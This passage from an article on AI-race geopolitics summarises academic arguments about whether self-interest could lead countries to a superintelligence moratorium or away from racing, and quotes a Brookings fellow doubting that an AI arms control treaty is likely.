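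The other form of agreement is a pause or a ban, which prevents the leading country from winning the race. Roussel and Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This depends on how likely the leading country thinks a disaster is. A government that expects to win safely has no selfish reason to stop, while one that considers disaster nearly certain should stop even if its rival continues, unless stopping would not reduce the danger.

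Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumption that racing is best whatever the other side does. They argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think. Their argument is more persuasive about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies, which compete with one another as well as with American ones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but told the news agency AFP before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
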